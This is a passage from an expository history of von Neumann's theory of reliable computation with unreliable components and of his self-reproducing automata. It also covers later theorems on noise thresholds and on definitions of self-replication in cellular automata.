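| 20,000 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 25,000 | 1.2 × 10⁻²³ | 5.5 × 10⁻²³ |

A second, approximate formula in the text matches the printed values well and gives 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ for 10,000 lines, although Godfrey says in a note that it is wrong and does not match them. The formula Godfrey used departs from the table, apparently because von Neumann had rounded a constant in it from about 0.063 to 0.062. The difference hardly affects his conclusions.

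Von Neumann applied the table to a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each operating once every 5 microseconds. To run for 8 hours between errors, the computer must complete 1.4 × 10¹³ tube operations without an error, which requires bundles of 14,000 lines. Each tube becomes three rows of 14,000 tubes, so the machine would need about 105 million. Adding 25 per cent more lines to each bundle would make it 1,600 times more reliable.

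He assumed that the brain has 10¹³ basic organs, counting parts of neurons separately, and that each is active ten times a second. He allowed one serious error in 10,000 years. This gives N = 28,000, or 23,000 if the 10¹³ organs already include the duplicates. Allowing an error every six months instead lowers the second figure only to 19,000. He concluded that multiplexing was impractical with the technology of the time but not unreasonable for the nervous system, at least in terms of size.

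### Von Neumann's doubts and McCulloch's answer

Von Neumann defended multiplexing as a model of the brain only with respect to size. He thought it followed "too slavishly" a fixed plan taken from mathematical logic, whereas the nervous system seemed more flexible, mixed digital with analog processes and worked with much less logical depth. He did see some similarities, since nerves are bundles of fibres and some groups of neurons might act as restoring organs.

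He also called his main assumption about errors unrealistic. Real neurons probably fail at different rates, and the rate for each may depend on its inputs, its history and its surroundings. Feedback can also make errors persist, because signals return to the same organs. As in 1948, he wanted a thermodynamic theory of error, and he said the lectures fell far short of one.

McCulloch took up the problem at von Neumann's request. In *The Stability of Biological Systems* (1957), McCulloch recalled that von Neumann used to ask how to get reliable results from unreliable elements, and why he could still think, speak and walk after three glasses of whiskey, which he knew was enough to change the thresholds of his neurons. Voting cannot correct a shift that affects every neuron at once, because the copies all go wrong together.

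McCulloch's answer used the fact that different combinations of logical functions can give the same result. He designed networks of three neurons, two feeding the third, in which a shift in every threshold changes what each neuron computes but leaves the final output the same. In other networks, the errors of one neuron are harmless unless another errs at the same moment. If each neuron has a 10 per cent chance of being in a faulty state, and the fault matters for only one of the four possible inputs, a single neuron gives a wrong answer once in 40 times and the best network of three once in 400.

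These networks solve an easier problem than von Neumann's. He had assumed that neurons fail regardless of their input, and McCulloch, Gesteland and colleagues admitted in *Three of von Neumann's Biological Questions* that adding further rows does not make their networks more reliable in that case. They considered their own model neurons more realistic. That is plausible for alcohol or fatigue, which act on thresholds, but less so for dying neurons, which McCulloch later said often fire whatever their input.

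McCulloch wrote in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* (1964) that von Neumann had been unhappy with his findings, because they required better neurons than he could expect in real brains, and far too many of them. McCulloch blamed the use of a single logical function, the treatment of errors as unrelated to a neuron's input, and the restriction to two inputs per neuron. His colleague Leo Verbeek dropped only the two-input restriction. With every neuron connected to every line of the incoming bundles, an error rate of about one in a million required 10 neurons per row instead of 5,000.

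Jack Cowan and Shmuel Winograd went further and spread each computation over many neurons, much as an error-correcting code spreads a message over many symbols. This needed far less duplication but many more connections. Both results depend on a neuron with many inputs failing no more often than one with two inputs. Verbeek used von Neumann's rate of one error in 200, but a more complicated component might well fail more often.

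### What later theorems settled

Mathematicians later found that von Neumann's heuristic limit of 1/6 was exactly right for one class of networks and that his two working limits were much too cautious. Their most precise results were for formulas, which are networks in which each component sends its output to only one other component. *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (Unger, 2007) describes the history. Nicholas Pippenger first proved that no formula can compute reliably above some error rate. Bruce Hajek and Timothy Weller then showed that the exact limit for formulas with three-input components is 1/6. William Evans and Leonard Schulman found the limit for every odd number of inputs, including about 23 per cent for five inputs.

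Hajek and Weller closed the gap between error rates of 0.0073 and 1/6 by changing the component that computes. *Reliable computation from contextual correlations* (2017) explains that their component keeps its output at least slightly better than chance, and votes among many copies of the computation then reduce the error. For components with two inputs, Evans and Pippenger showed that Sheffer organs can compute reliably up to an error rate of (3 − √7)/4, or about 8.9 per cent, and Unger proved that no other two-input components can tolerate a higher rate.

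| Inputs per component | Von Neumann's working limit | Exact limit for formulas | No network can work at or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.07% | 8.9% | 14.6% |
| 3 | 0.73% | 16.7% | 21.1% |

The last column covers networks that reuse their outputs, as real computers do. The exact limit for these networks is still unknown, though Unger conjectured that it is also 8.9 per cent when components have two inputs. The known exact limits still depend on von Neumann's least realistic assumption, that every component fails independently and at the same fixed rate.

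Evans and Schulman obtained the last column by measuring information, which is close to the kind of theory von Neumann had asked for. Sun (2025) works through the argument in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*. A component with error rate ε passes on at most a fraction (1 − 2ε)² of the information its output should carry about any one input of the network. With k inputs per component, the number of paths can grow by a factor of k at each step. If k(1 − 2ε)² is 1 or less, the extra paths cannot make up for the losses, and a large network's output carries almost no information about some of its inputs. Above 1, a reliable network must still be deeper than one with faultless components. For three inputs and an error rate of 10 per cent, the minimum depth for a large problem rises by about two thirds.

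Theorists also confirmed von Neumann's estimate that the required bundle size grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations. According to Tan, Ho and Chuang (2023), in *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise*, Roland Dobrushin and Sergei Ortyukov made this rigorous. Péter Gács and Anna Gál were among those who proved that some functions require this logarithmic factor. One example is determining whether the number of "yes" inputs is odd, where changing any input changes the answer. For n inputs, a faultless network needs about n components to do this, and an unreliable one needs at least n log n, up to a constant factor.

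These lower bounds include the components needed to put the data into a protected form and take it out again. Krishna and Zémor (2025), in *Tradeoffs on the volume of fault-tolerant circuits*, left those components out of the count and asked whether a network could then compute with a fixed amount of duplication. They proved that it cannot if it uses a standard (linear) code, corrects more and more errors as it grows, and carries out each operation on the coded data in a fixed number of steps. Their components have at most two inputs, so a result can depend on only a few lines in a fixed number of steps. Cowan and Winograd had avoided that restriction by adding connections.

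Von Neumann's components had only two signal values, on and off. Tan and colleagues showed that a third value can be used to mark that an error has occurred, which raises the tolerable error rate for two-input components from 8.9 per cent to 1/6 (about 16.7 per cent). *Doeblin Curves* (2026) extends the information argument to components with any number of signal values, and so sets limits on what networks of these components can compute.

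## How a machine could build a copy of itself

The networks in von Neumann's error calculations take in and give out signals but, unlike living cells, they don't reproduce. In his 1946 letter, he had recommended studying viruses partly because they reproduce. In the last part of *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, he asked whether an automaton could build other automata, including an exact copy of itself.

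Von Neumann began with a puzzle about "complication", his informal word for how highly organised an automaton is. Organisms reproduce without losing complication, and over the course of evolution they have had descendants more complicated than themselves. Yet an automaton that builds another seems to need a complete description of the product, along with the equipment to interpret the description and do the work. The maker would then have to be more complicated than what it makes, and each generation would be simpler than the last.

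### From Turing's machine to a machine that builds

Von Neumann based his solution on a paper Turing published about twelve years earlier. Turing's automaton has a fixed number of internal states and works on a paper tape divided into squares, each either marked or blank. It reads one square at a time, and its present state and the content of that square determine how it moves the tape, what it writes and which state it enters next. A finite table of these responses defines the automaton completely.

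Turing then designed a universal automaton, which can imitate any other. It reads the other automaton's table from its tape and looks up what that automaton would do at each step. It can do the work of an automaton twice its size, because a larger automaton only requires a longer description on the tape. Von Neumann called this ability "no more mysterious than the ability to read a dictionary and a grammar".

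Turing's automaton produces only marks on a tape. For an automaton that could build other automata, von Neumann imagined a reservoir with large numbers of elementary parts floating in it, which the automaton could pick up and join together. He thought that roughly a dozen kinds of part would be enough. He described eight of them to a group of friends in June 1948, according to *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966), which Arthur Burks edited and completed after von Neumann's death. Four of the eight produce or combine signals. The others are a rigid girder, a muscle that contracts when stimulated, a part that welds and a part that cuts. An automaton could test a part that bumped into it to find out which kind it was, since a muscle contracts and a girder does not pass on a signal.

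Von Neumann had to judge how complex the machine's parts should be. Parts as capable as whole organisms would leave nothing to explain, while parts as small as atoms would draw the designer into problems of physics and chemistry. He also ignored the supply of energy. He admitted that taking the parts for granted left out half of the problem, possibly the more important half.

### The construction

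The instructions in the design are structures made of the same floating parts, and they do the job of Turing's tape. One version was a chain of girders, with a side piece at a joint standing for 1 and a bare joint for 0. Von Neumann combined the following automata.

| Automaton | What it is or does |
|---|---|
| A | Builds any automaton from an instruction that describes it |
| B | Copies any instruction |
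| C | Controls A and B |
| D | A, B and C joined together |
| E | D with an instruction describing D inserted in it |

Suppose D holds an instruction that describes some automaton X. C first makes A build X. Then C makes B copy the instruction, inserts the copy into X, and releases X into the reservoir. If the instruction describes D itself, the product is another D containing the same instruction. D with this instruction is E, so E has reproduced itself.

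The instruction in E describes only D, which does not include the instruction. This avoids an infinite regress, in which a description of E would have to contain a description of itself, and so on without end. A follows the instruction to build the offspring's D, and B copies the instruction into the offspring without interpreting it. The design process is not circular either. A, B and C work with any instruction, so a designer can finish D before writing its description.

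The instruction must be both followed to build the new machine and copied into it. If A had a description of itself, it could build a second A, but the second one would have no instruction and could build nothing. B can copy instructions but cannot build another B.

In lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, von Neumann changed the order of the steps so that B made two copies of the instruction at the start, because A used one up as it built. He also explained why the automaton needs a description instead of examining itself and copying what it finds. The parts of a machine connect in all directions, so it is hard to keep track of which ones the copier has already recorded. A description is easier to copy because it is a chain with a beginning and an end.

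About three years later, von Neumann gave a deeper reason for copying from a description. To examine a working machine, the copier has to stimulate its parts, which can set off other parts and change the machine before the copier has finished. He also suspected that copying without a description would lead to logical paradoxes, but at least in special cases it does not. According to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025), later researchers designed small patterns that reproduce by inspecting themselves.

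### Mutations and genes

With a small change, E can make another automaton as well as a copy of itself. If the instruction describes both D and another automaton, F, each round of reproduction yields a new D, a copy of the whole instruction, and an F.

Von Neumann used this version to show what happens when one element changes at random. If the change is in the part of the instruction that describes F, the parent makes a different by-product, F′, but A, B and C are intact, so reproduction continues. B copies the altered instruction like any other, so all later generations make F′ too.

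If a change occurs in the part of the instruction that describes D, the parent still works, but it usually builds an offspring with a faulty A, B or C that cannot reproduce. Damage to the parent's own A, B or C usually stops it from reproducing properly. Von Neumann concluded that most random changes would be lethal, but this depends on how much of the instruction describes D and how much describes F, and he gave no figures for either.

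Von Neumann compared the instruction to a gene, the copying by B to the duplication of genetic material, and F to an enzyme that a gene causes the cell to make. But he noted that the instruction describes the offspring completely, whereas a real gene probably contains only "general pointers, general cues". He thought these simplifications were important in themselves, and that biologists would be far from understanding reproduction until they had studied them.

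In 1953, James Watson and Francis Crick described DNA as two paired strands, each of which can serve as a template for a new partner. Biologists later worked out how cells use DNA, and the logic is similar to von Neumann's. Enzymes copy the DNA whatever its sequence means, as B does, while other machinery reads the sequence to make proteins, as A reads its orders. The DNA also contains the instructions for making both the enzymes and this machinery. Cotler and colleagues point out that von Neumann separated these two uses before anyone knew the structure of DNA, but this does not show that he influenced the biologists.

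Von Neumann's machine assembles a finished offspring beside itself, whereas a cell grows and divides, and each half inherits working machinery and a membrane. Von Neumann was right that genes hold general cues rather than a complete description of the organism. Human DNA has about three billion letters, too few to list the positions of the tens of trillions of cells in a body. But he was wrong to expect most mutations to be lethal. Every person is born with dozens of new ones, and most have little or no effect.

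### A minimum level of complication

Von Neumann concluded from his construction that an automaton below some minimum level of complication can make only automata simpler than itself, while one above that level can make its equal or something more complicated.

Von Neumann did not define complication exactly. In the Illinois lectures, he said he meant how involved an object's operations are, so an object that can do very difficult things ranks high. He said nobody yet knew how to measure this. Even by the crudest measure, the number of parts, he had no good estimate of the minimum, though he guessed it was in the millions. He expected a definition to come from studying examples, as the concepts of energy and entropy had come from long study of simple physical systems.

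The construction supports only half of the conclusion. One self-reproducing automaton is enough to refute the rule that a maker must be more complicated than its product. But to prove that there is a minimum complexity, von Neumann would have needed an argument that covered every automaton below it, which he did not have.

The construction also does not explain how complication increases. A can build an automaton larger than itself, but only from an instruction as complicated as the product. For descendants to become more complicated than their ancestors, something has to improve the instruction. Von Neumann had shown only that random changes to the instruction can be passed on.

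### The grid of 29 states

A machine in a reservoir has to move parts into contact with each other, which complicates the design without adding to its logic. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested using a grid of cells instead, and von Neumann worked on this version for about a year, starting in September 1952.

The grid is an endless flat sheet of square cells, each in one of 29 states. At each step, all cells update at once by the same rule. A cell's next state depends on its own present state and those of the four cells that share a side with it. Systems of this kind are now called cellular automata.

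| Kind of state | Number | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission | 16 | Carry pulses in one of four directions; each is ordinary or special, and resting or excited |
| Confluent | 4 | Combine pulses from several lines, or split one line into several |
| Unexcitable | 1 | Serves as empty space |
| Sensitised | 8 | Intermediate stages between an empty cell and a working one |

Only signals move in this world, so a machine builds by changing the states of distant cells. A pulse sent into an empty cell sensitises it, and the pulses and gaps that follow determine which of nine resting states it takes. For example, one pulse and four gaps produce a cell that carries ordinary signals to the right, while four pulses in a row produce a confluent cell. Special pulses turn ordinary and confluent cells back into empty space, and ordinary pulses do the same to special cells. A machine can therefore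 extend an arm across empty space, build a cell at the far end and erase the arm as it withdraws.

The machine reads its instructions from a row of cells that serves as a tape. The tape gives the position and size of the rectangle to fill, then the state of every cell in it. In von Neumann's coding, describing a rectangle of n cells takes at least 2n + 12 cells, so no automaton can hold a complete description of itself. As in the reservoir, the machine therefore keeps a description of everything except the tape and copies the tape separately.

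Von Neumann never finished the design. His manuscript stops shortly before he completes the unit that reads and writes the tape, and some of its errors required considerable redesign to fix. He had also planned chapters on two other models, one built from neuron-like elements that tire after firing and one based on equations like those for diffusion in a fluid.

Burks, who had helped design the ENIAC, corrected the errors, completed the tape unit and set out how the rest of the machine would work. In his version, the machine builds the offspring from the description, copies the tape, and sends in a pulse to start the offspring working. In his final chapter, he shows that a machine in the 29-state grid can reproduce itself and do everything Turing's universal automaton can do. James Thatcher worked out the constructing part in full detail in a separate study.

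The machine is called a universal constructor, but it builds only the patterns made up of resting cells. It can reproduce because it consists of resting cells itself until something starts it. Some other patterns can exist only if they are there from the beginning, such as a block of nine cells with a certain sensitised cell in the middle and resting confluent cells around it.

Von Neumann wrote less than a page about evolution. He noted that automata spreading across the grid would eventually collide, and that these conflicts might allow something like natural selection. He thought the conditions for this could be complicated and left them for later study. *Towards a Self-Replicating Turing Machine* (2023) returns to his questions with a different model but adds little to what he wrote about evolution.

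### Smaller replicators

Von Neumann's machine was too large for the computers of his time. Programmers have since implemented it, according to the 2005 paper *Self-Replicating Strands that Self-Assemble into User-Specified Meshes*. A computer in 2005 would still have needed many weeks of continuous running to make one copy of the machine and its tape.

Other researchers looked for simpler designs. Edgar Codd reduced the number of states from 29 to 8, according to Cotler and colleagues. Christopher Langton then argued that a replicator does not have to be a universal computer. He designed a small loop that cannot do general computation but still reproduces by using a description of itself, much as von Neumann's machine does.

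| Design | Cells in the replicator | States per cell |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann | 50,000 to 200,000 (estimate) | 29 |
| Langton | 86 | 8 |
| Byl | 12 | 6 |
| Reggia and colleagues | 5 | 6 |

A five-cell replicator does not show that a minimum of millions of parts is far too high, because the parts are not comparable. Each cell in a grid follows a rule that may specify much of the copying process, and a designer can make the replicator smaller by putting more into the rule. Von Neumann himself had said that the minimum would depend on how one defined the parts. The small loops might also not reproduce in the sense he had in mind.

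### What counts as reproduction

In 1949, von Neumann recognized that a growing crystal makes more of itself, though nobody would call it self-reproducing in the same sense as an organism. He suggested that a true self-reproducer must also be able to undergo changes that its offspring inherit.

Edward Moore proposed the first formal test for self-reproduction on grids. A pattern passes if the number of separate copies of it eventually exceeds any limit. Trivial patterns also pass, such as a single black cell that turns its neighbours black, so later researchers added conditions to exclude them. Alvy Ray Smith required the pattern to be capable of universal computation, which also excludes Langton's loop. Jason Lohn and James Reggia required only that the pattern change shape.

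Cotler and colleagues proved that a world that allows universal computation need not allow reproduction, even if reproduction requires only unlimited copies of a pattern that changes over time. Their counterexample is a one-dimensional grid in which reading heads, like that of Turing's automaton, move along a tape. Each head marks the cells it passes and stops for good if it comes close to another head or reaches a cell that another head has marked. A single head can carry out any computation, but no head can build another or pass information to one.

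This qualifies von Neumann's remark that extending Turing's result to machines that build machines involved "no difficulty in principle". The extension also depends on the world the machines are in. His reservoir and his grid both allow one machine to assemble another, because he designed them to. Cotler and colleagues also found that a grid supports self-reproduction if it can simulate every other grid of the same dimension, cell by cell.

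The same distinction applies to computer programs that print their own text. They copy a description but not the machinery, which is the computer that runs them.

*Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (Doubrovinski, 2026) proposes a definition close to von Neumann's suggestion about inherited changes. Under this definition, a self-reproducer must multiply without limit and consist of a code and a machine. Offspring inherit changes to the code but not to the machine, because the parent uses the code to build each offspring a new machine. The code must fully determine the machine, and removing the machine must stop the copying of the code.

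Doubrovinski proved that this definition excludes both the spreading black cell and worlds whose rules copy every pattern. In a simplified model, he also proved that just watching a replicator cannot show whether it builds its offspring's machine from a description or copies the machine directly. An observer has to change something and see whether the offspring inherit the change. The definition should include the machine that von Neumann and Burks designed and exclude A and B on their own, but so far Doubrovinski has proved this only under further assumptions about how the machine behaves.
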